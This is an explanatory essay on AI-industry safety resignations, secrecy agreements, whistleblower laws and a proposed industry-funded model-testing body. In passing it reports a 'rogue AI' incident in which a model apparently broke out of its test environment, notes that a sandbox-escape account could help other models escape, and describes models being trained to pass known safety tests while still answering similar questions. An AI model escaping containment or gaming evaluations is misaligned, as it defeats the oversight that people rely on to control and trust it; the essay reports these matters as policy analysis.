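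*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) describes three grounds on which workers claim a say over harmful technology. They may be subject to the system, have built it, or know it more closely than anyone else. Google's staff built Gemini, but they can't know what it does on a classified network. The Maven protesters could point to a particular program and kind of drone video, but their successors have to object to what the Pentagon might be doing, and managers can always reply that the protesters have no evidence of misuse. Anthropic has the same problem. Turner notes that even its chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

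Even a successful protest may only change who does the work. Maven continued after Google left, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war. Protesters could stop a use entirely only if staff at every capable company jointly refused to work on it, or if the law forbade it. Google and OpenAI employees attempted such a refusal in a joint letter in February, but both companies now have agreements with the Pentagon.

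## Resignations over safety and ethics

Alex Turner, Sofia Liguori and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned over military work, and their companies continued it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, helps explain why this is common. Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (staying and complaining). Loyal members put up with more before they leave, so they also complain for longer.

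Exit can hurt an organisation, but it also removes the people who complain most. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which gave poor service even after truck companies began to compete with it. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the managers lost their loudest critics, and they could ignore the lost income because the state covered it. Similarly, if its most worried researchers leave one by one, an AI company with rich investors can afford to replace them, and the remaining staff will argue less about safety.

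Leaving can also strengthen a protest. Managers listen more to people who might leave, and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 just by threatening to quit. A person who publicly explains a resignation can also help colleagues who stay. Hirschman asked why American officials who opposed the Vietnam War so rarely resigned in public protest. Many thought they could prevent worse decisions by staying, an excuse that becomes more persuasive as the policy gets worse. Those who left still had to live with the war. Likewise, quitting OpenAI would not protect anyone from a model that the company lost control of, so a researcher who fears that has reason to keep arguing after leaving.

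| Who left | Job | Stated reason | Company's answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Vice president of research, with other senior staff | Bigger models needed more work on safety | Wished them well | They founded Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Said it was proud of its safety record | He set up a forecasting group |
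| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Chief scientist | None beyond a new project | Praised him | He founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of Superalignment | Products came before safety | Agreed it had more to do | He joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | A world "in peril" | Thanked him | He planned to study poetry |
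| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher and economist | Advertising in ChatGPT | Said adverts would not affect answers | The adverts went ahead |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | A reckless race to superintelligence | Pointed to its safeguards | He campaigned for political limits |

### The split that created Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with several colleagues, some of whom had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. He has said that the group expected models to keep improving as they got bigger, and thought developers needed to work on safety as well as size. He later said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people he trusted and try his own. OpenAI announced his departure in friendly terms and expected the new venture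 to focus more on research than on products.

That prediction was wrong. Anthropic now sells one of the leading families of AI models and was valued at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a few months before OpenAI published a similar framework. OpenAI might have written one anyway, but a competitor's published policy made it harder to go without one.

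The split had drawbacks too. Two years before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI lost a group of senior people who cared about safety and might have influenced that decision. The split also added another fast competitor to the race, and Anthropic gave the need to keep up with competitors as its main reason for weakening its policy in 2026.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit contract that would have kept him from criticising the company. Other OpenAI researchers, including William Saunders and Steven Adler, left over similar worries, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

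Sutskever announced his departure in May without complaint, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts him among those who left amid disputes over safety. That is a reasonable inference from his vote to dismiss Altman and the name of his next company, Safe Superintelligence, but Sutskever did not give that reason himself.

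Leike was much more direct than Sutskever. Days after Sutskever's announcement, he wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Six people familiar with the Superalignment team later supported his complaint about computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do. Within weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

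### Two resignations in one week

Sharma's letter of February 2026 was harder to check. He wrote that the world was in peril "from a whole series of interconnected crises", and a footnote referred readers to the idea of a "poly-crisis" underpinned by a "meta-crisis". Gizmodo called the threat he described vague and mostly undefined, and a commentator quoted by PC Gamer joked that the AI safety resignation letter had become "a distinct literary genre". Sharma also wrote that he had seen how hard it was, at Anthropic and elsewhere, to let values govern actions, but he gave no example of a decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

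Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the company began testing adverts in ChatGPT. In an essay for the New York Times, she accepted that AI is expensive and that advertising isn't always wrong. She objected because people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers and not to share conversations with advertisers. She expected the first adverts to follow those rules, but feared that the revenue would give OpenAI a reason to relax them later.

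She also proposed alternatives, including having businesses that profit from AI subsidize ordinary users, and binding independent oversight of users' data. Her essay shows that a resignation can be specific without revealing secrets, since anyone can watch whether OpenAI keeps its rules on advertising.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned. He had studied mathematics at Cambridge and traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023 through a programme for people new to AI research. There he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text, images and code. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile that appears in Hindustan Times, describes a friend trying to persuade him to give up pretraining because it could be dangerous. He continued, assuming that governments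 would jointly slow development if they ever had to.

In May 2026 Jacob Coxon moved to Anthropic, which he thought was more open about safety. The Hugging Face attack that July increased his fears. He raised them with his managers, and about a week before leaving he arranged to switch from training models to making them safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. The switch did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

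On 8 September he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", though many executives used milder words with the press. He thought many OpenAI staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful.

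The posts were less despairing than most headlines about them. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, because he thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more realistic. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. He ended by asking other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

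The first post had more than 115 million views a day later and 169 million by 13 September, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times.

Coxon had prepared for some publicity. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, he revised the posts several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share them. Kokotajlo shared them within ten minutes. The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the first post. Critics took this as evidence of a coordinated plot to win rules that favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and asked for advice afterwards. Planning an announcement with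 journalists and friends is normal. It cannot explain most of the attention, since Kokotajlo had only 50,000 followers.

Lichtenberg attributes the attention Coxon received to timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, few people were angry about AI. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, so Coxon had an audience ready to distrust the industry. Lichtenberg also cites research on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. True and false claims can spread this way equally easily, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

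### Colleagues, executives and Congress

The clearest difference from earlier resignations was that senior colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Within hours, he wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He also stressed that current models posed a relatively low risk. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* included this caveat, but many other reports left it out.

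Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research leader, wrote that senior employees were the most concerned, according to Nolan. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a joint slowdown. Hubinger and Williams were giving personal estimates, and the gap between 10% and 70% shows how poorly anyone can measure the risk. But they worked for the companies they were criticising. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that this agreement among employees turned one man's claim into a disclosure.

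Staff were less surprised than the public. The Irish Times quoted an Anthropic employee's message to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public". Some employees of the leading companies then urged executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

Anthropic's first official response was a statement to CBS about the strength of its safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. On CNN the next day he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was objecting to the whole industry, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*.

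That was a generous reading of Coxon, who had just written that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. Coxon also thought a ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted slower progress without a halt in training. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of Armageddon irresponsible.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within three days. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who leads the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, described the risk as "scary as hell". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a special committee on AI, and Anna Paulina Luna, a House Republican, wanted a special session. Congressional leaders were much calmer. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" (Solender, 2026, *Congress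 gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*).

### How much a resignation proves

A resignation is good evidence of what the person believes, especially if leaving means giving up money. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept shares in OpenAI, which he described in November as "blood money" while also saying that he liked money. After people mocked him, he promised to give the shares' value to AI safety organisations. The remark was embarrassing, but slowing OpenAI down would probably make those shares worth less, so he was still arguing against his own financial interest.

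Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that Coxon could report what people at both companies thought. But he sees little reason to trust AI researchers on how the rest of the world works, and says he has never seen one explain convincingly how a hostile AI would kill every human. He also complains that warnings of extinction attract more investment to the companies that issue them.

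Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The comparison is fair to Coxon, whose job was pretraining, but doesn't fit Hubinger, who works on the problem full time. Marcus's objection applies to both. Knowing how models behave helps to predict whether people could lose control of one, but it helps much less in predicting what would happen afterwards.

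Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. Leike's complaint about computing power was a better guide to what his employer was doing wrong, though far fewer people read it.

AI researchers' concerns about human extinction were already public before Coxon's posts. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers published in 2024, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The main new information in Coxon's posts was that people inside the leading companies took this risk seriously enough to quit.

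People who resign are also few and unrepresentative. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and hardly any have left with a public warning. Satisfied employees have no reason to announce that they are staying, and some worried employees will keep quiet because they need the salary or fear the company. The 1,100 signatures on the July statement are better evidence of how widely employees share the concern, though the statement asked for much less than Coxon did.

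What people do after resigning can help explain why they left. Amodei's group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic to build the same technology, Leike went to a competitor and Sutskever started one. People who make such moves might gain from criticising a former employer, and they clearly don't think everyone should stop building advanced AI. Leike kept doing alignment research, so his move was consistent with his complaint. Anthropic's founders have more difficulty showing that their move was consistent with theirs, because their company has built some of the most powerful models.

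Other people left over harms that were already happening. Suchir Balaji quit OpenAI in 2024 because he believed the company had broken copyright law by training on other people's work, which he considered a more immediate threat than the future dangers that worried his colleagues. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise protests at Google and left in 2019, has argued that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the damage companies do with AI now. These departures support Coxon's complaint that companies set their own limits, but not his prediction. Hitzig made the same point about advertising in demanding independent oversight.

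### Staying so that someone worse doesn't get the job

The usual argument for staying is that a less careful person would take over the work. This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. A company can replace one competent pretraining researcher with another who does nearly the same thing, so Coxon's absence probably made little difference to Anthropic's models. But if the head of alignment research left, the successor might be less able or less willing to object, and the work could suffer for months.

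Anthropic's leaders apply a version of this argument to the whole company. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". Coxon called this reasoning a "hubristic gamble" and thought that nobody should launch it from a private company's internal Slack. He argued that a company taking such a risk on everyone's behalf should be far more certain that no safer path exists.

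Coxon is right that Amodei's argument is too convenient. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, Amodei's group founded Anthropic as a more careful rival to OpenAI, and Sutskever then started his own company. Each founder could claim to be more responsible than the competitors, and each added to the competition that now makes slowing down so difficult. Still, Amodei is right that if one company stopped alone, the rest would keep racing, and Coxon's preference for an agreement between companies suggests that he accepts this.

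Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that even safety work at Anthropic felt like being "complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Safety research does help a company sell more powerful models, because customers and regulators want to know that the models have been tested. But the same research could prevent a disaster, and a company that lost all its safety staff might well continue without them. His view is therefore convincing to someone who doubts that the safety work will be finished in time, but much less so to someone who thinks it could succeed.

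However, the person who stays has to keep speaking. Hirschman warned that an organisation can get used to its internal critics. Managers come to expect their objections, listen politely and go ahead, and the critics feel they have done their duty. Hubinger avoided this by writing publicly. His words carried weight because he still led the alignment team, but he might never have written them if Coxon had not left. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay worked better together than either would have alone.

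That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, tried to make such cooperation more deliberate by announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Members of an organised group can threaten to leave together, and managers cannot end the pressure by accepting one person's notice.

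### Changes that a resignation caused

Some events that soon followed these departures would have happened anyway. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon's posts, but legislators had already passed it. Six members of the House had proposed security audits for the most powerful models in July. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told Reuters late that month that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Bernie Sanders was preparing his bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon resigned.

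The Hugging Face attack explains much of the rest. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI about the attack the day after Coxon's posts. A subcommittee he chairs held a hearing on 30 September that dealt partly with the attack. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

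Coxon seems to have widened the debate. Cruz discussed Coxon's posts on a daytime television show, and lawmakers who rarely talked about AI joined in. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a week after the posts, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. In October the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify as the council considered AI safety bills. He was invited because he had resigned, though the council had its own reasons for considering the bills.

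Coxon's influence on Amodei is harder to judge. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay never mentions him. Amodei gave other reasons for it, including the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had already paused some training in August, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the day before Coxon's posts that he expected companies to slow down voluntarily, The National reported. Amodei may also have started on his plan before Coxon's posts, since it was detailed and his main competitors replied within hours. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing and readership more than its content.

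The earlier resignations changed less. OpenAI's board set up its safety committee within two weeks of Leike's criticism, which probably added urgency, but the board had a separate reason to act because OpenAI was starting to train a new model. OpenAI also dissolved the team that Leike and Sutskever had led, so safety research lost advocates inside the company when they left. Kokotajlo changed OpenAI more by refusing to sign his exit contract than by leaving. Sharma's letter had no visible effect on Anthropic, which later that month dropped its promise to pause.

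Coxon now thinks that departures will not be enough. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters who wanted a ban on AI that builds its own successors. He told AFP that he would like to do safety research but there was not enough time, and that "it's a political problem now, not a technical problem", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

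## Secrecy agreements and legal protection for staff who speak

Two kinds of contract can stop former staff from speaking. A confidentiality agreement, which AI developers routinely require, forbids them to disclose what they learned at work, such as an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the employer, even using only public facts. Jacob Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic without revealing any of their secrets, criticism that only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid. Until May 2024, OpenAI also demanded non-disparagement agreements from departing staff.

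### OpenAI's exit papers

Vox reported that month that OpenAI gave departing staff a release to sign. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Equity makes up much of an AI researcher's pay, and those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).

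Within days of the Vox report, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, but Vox then found similar terms in company documents that he had signed. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but a threat can pressure people to sign without being carried out.

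Press coverage forced this change, and the law had little to do with it. Former OpenAI staff still owed the company confidentiality, so although they could now call it reckless, they could not publish the test results that might prove it.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule forbids anyone to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

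The complaint rested on a clear rule, but the rule covers only part of what staff might want to report. Building a dangerous model is not a securities violation, although misleading investors about safety can be.

### Dangers that break no law

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. Whistleblower laws mostly protect workers who report lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned the government.

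Federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but only if they work for the government. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. New York is an exception, so a researcher in a developer's New York office may have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked companies to make four promises. First, they would not make or enforce agreements against criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested pay. Second, they would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Third, they would also allow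 staff to raise concerns publicly, provided the staff protected trade secrets. Fourth, they would not punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Only one current employee, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, signed openly. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

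Companies have good reason to object to the fourth request. It would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed and then publish material useful to competitors or attackers. An account of how a model escaped its sandbox, for example, might help another model do the same. The signatories partly addressed this concern by accepting that staff should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one exists.

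Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of this conflict, because an official can read a secret without publishing it. But then the public has to rely on the official to act.

### Protection in California, Europe and Congress

California has a law on AI whistleblowers, the European Union has extended an older whistleblower law to AI, and a bill is pending in the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
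|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who is covered | Staff who handle the risk of serious incidents; other employees for lawbreaking only | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Danger of a catastrophe, or breaches of the law | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, federal lawbreaking and specific dangers |
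| To whom | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company or a public authority, and sometimes the public | The company or the federal government, including Congress |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000, plus damages and court orders | Set by each country | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers whose models take enormous computing power to train. It gives its widest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could lead to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass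 destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

These conditions would exclude a criminal gang directing a model to shut down hospitals, because people would be in charge. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so this clause does not help Google staff worried about the Pentagon's use of Gemini. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, New York's law covers serious harm to even one person. The institute also notes that courts may have to decide which staff are covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

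Developers often use contractors to test models, but the whistleblower clauses do not protect contractors from retaliation. The unprotected contractors include Anthropic's resident evaluators.

SB 53 better protects staff who report lawbreaking. Any employee can report a breach of its safety rules, including a false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the law's main success. Reports must go to the company or the authorities, and the law does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press. Its term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

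SB 53 also makes it easier to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its planned erotic mode and raised concerns about children. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Sayidali and colleagues point out that hardly anyone could prove otherwise. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the law would probably not have helped this executive, because her known concerns did not involve the kind of catastrophe it defines.

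The $10,000 penalty for retaliation is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, and is a hundredth of the maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's safety rules. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received, which should give the public some idea of whether staff use the law.

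A 2019 EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects staff who reasonably believe that a company has broken the law or probably will. It does not cover every danger that is legal, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. Staff can report straight to a public authority, and they can go public if nobody acts in time, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. They cannot sign these rights away, so exit agreements like OpenAI's could not lawfully block such a report in the EU.

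Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. He said that AI companies' severance and secrecy agreements had a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to contact the federal government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. His bill would protect private AI staff who report a substantial and specific danger, roughly as existing law protects government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have never interpreted this standard as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Whistleblowers would have six years to bring a claim but would get no reward, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

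The bill has support from both parties and, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, from 22 outside groups (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). But it is before a committee that Grassley does not chair, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed only one of that committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time the defence bill stalled in the Senate on a 50–46 vote, ten votes short of what it needed, for a reason unrelated to whistleblowers: Democrats were protesting against the Iran war (E&E News' *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language*).

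In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Both his bill and the defence bill were still pending in November, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

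Congress could also weaken California's protection without changing its whistleblower clauses. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company's draft federal bill would leave whistleblower laws to the states but set national standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Much of what staff in California can now report is breaches of the state's disclosure rules. If Congress replaced those rules with weaker ones, staff could still report lawbreaking, but fewer practices would be illegal.

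### A researcher and a skipped test

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco discovers that her company released a model without running one of its tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Her manager says the launch couldn't wait. She thinks the company was reckless, but she doesn't know of any law that required the test.

An AI company that skips a safety test may be breaking the law. California's SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company promised the test in its framework, skipping it is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee could report the violation to the attorney general, even if their job has nothing to do with safety.

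If the company had instead promised the test only in an internal plan, or in a partly voluntary document like OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, she would have to rely on the clause about catastrophic danger. A skipped test is hard to use as evidence of danger because nobody knows what the result would have been. She would have a better case if an earlier version of the model had come close to the danger threshold. Even if she met the standard, she might keep her job while the model stayed on sale. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

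If she worked in Paris, the AI Act would help her more. It requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to test them with up-to-date methods, so she could reasonably suspect a breach. The company might answer that its other tests were enough, but she would not lose her protection over an honest mistake. She could report anonymously to the European AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. She could send the same report from San Francisco, but European law probably would not stop her American employer from dismissing her.

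Grassley's bill would let her take her concern to a federal agency or a member of Congress. It covers a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, so she would again need some evidence about the model beyond the missing test. But she would not have to argue that more than 50 people might be hurt.

Until Congress passes the bill, older federal laws might help an employee who speaks out in some cases. Workers at publicly traded companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected when they report fraud against shareholders. This could protect an Anthropic employee who reported that the company had told investors about a test it never ran. If a developer lied about a test to win a government contract, an employee could sue on the government's behalf and might receive part of any money recovered.

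### Policies and support groups

After the exit papers became public, some companies put in writing what their staff may say. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses. In October it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. DeepMind's contracts still contained the lifelong ban that Sofia Liguori made public in 2026.

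SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and show the reports to its directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023. But if only a small safety team can use the channel, managers may guess who wrote a report, and the law does not explicitly forbid them from finding out.

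Outside groups can help someone who is not sure whether a concern is serious, or which law applies. Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's co-authors, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that lets staff put questions anonymously to independent experts without handing over confidential material. Before risking her job, the researcher in San Francisco could ask these experts whether the missing test mattered. Psst, another nonprofit, stores insiders' information securely and can connect people who have the same concern about the same company, which makes it harder for the company to dismiss the concern as one person's grudge.

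Pamela Mishkin's Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project among AI researchers, The Irish Times reported. By September 2026, some AI staff were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. California law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and if a developer doesn't, any of its employees can report it.

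## An industry-funded standards body under government supervision

If a whistleblower tells an official that a company skipped a safety test, the official needs someone who can run it. Few governments employ enough people with the skill, and fewer own enough chips. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed that AI developers pay for a body to test their most powerful models under US government supervision. He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

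### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces rules for its members and is funded by their fees. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public has to join, and FINRA has more than 3,000 members. It can demand a firm's records, fine a firm, ban a broker from the industry or expel a member, and expulsion usually ends the business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit most rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that much power without a government check. FINRA's board must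 also have more public members than industry members, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

This arrangement can miss even very large frauds. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's firm, but neither found his fraud before he confessed in 2008.

Still, although brokers fund FINRA, they can't switch to a more lenient regulator. By contrast, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the bonds they were selling and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later collapsed. The Council on Foreign Relations article treats this arrangement as the closest comparison to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

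### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the new body choose a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and update them regularly. Any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class", whether open or closed and regardless of its country of origin. Start-ups and academics whose models scored lower would be exempt.

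Developers of frontier-class models would share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for skills such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories would help with national security tests. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that handed over a model three days before launch would arguably have complied.

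At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model on them. In a safety test, the developer would probably train the model to refuse those particular questions, so that it looked harmless while still answering similar ones. Hassabis suggested replacing outdated tests about every three months.

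The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis didn't say how many seats they would have, and his plan has no equivalent of FINRA's public majority. Industry would provide most of the money, since the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and run large tests on expensive chips.

Developers would take part voluntarily until the testing had proved "effective and robust". After that, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. He didn't say who would judge when the tests were good enough, and Congress would probably have to pass a law to make them compulsory. During the voluntary period, a developer that waited a month for test results would lose a month to any competitor that didn't wait, which is the problem the two labs had in the earlier example.

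Finally, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary".

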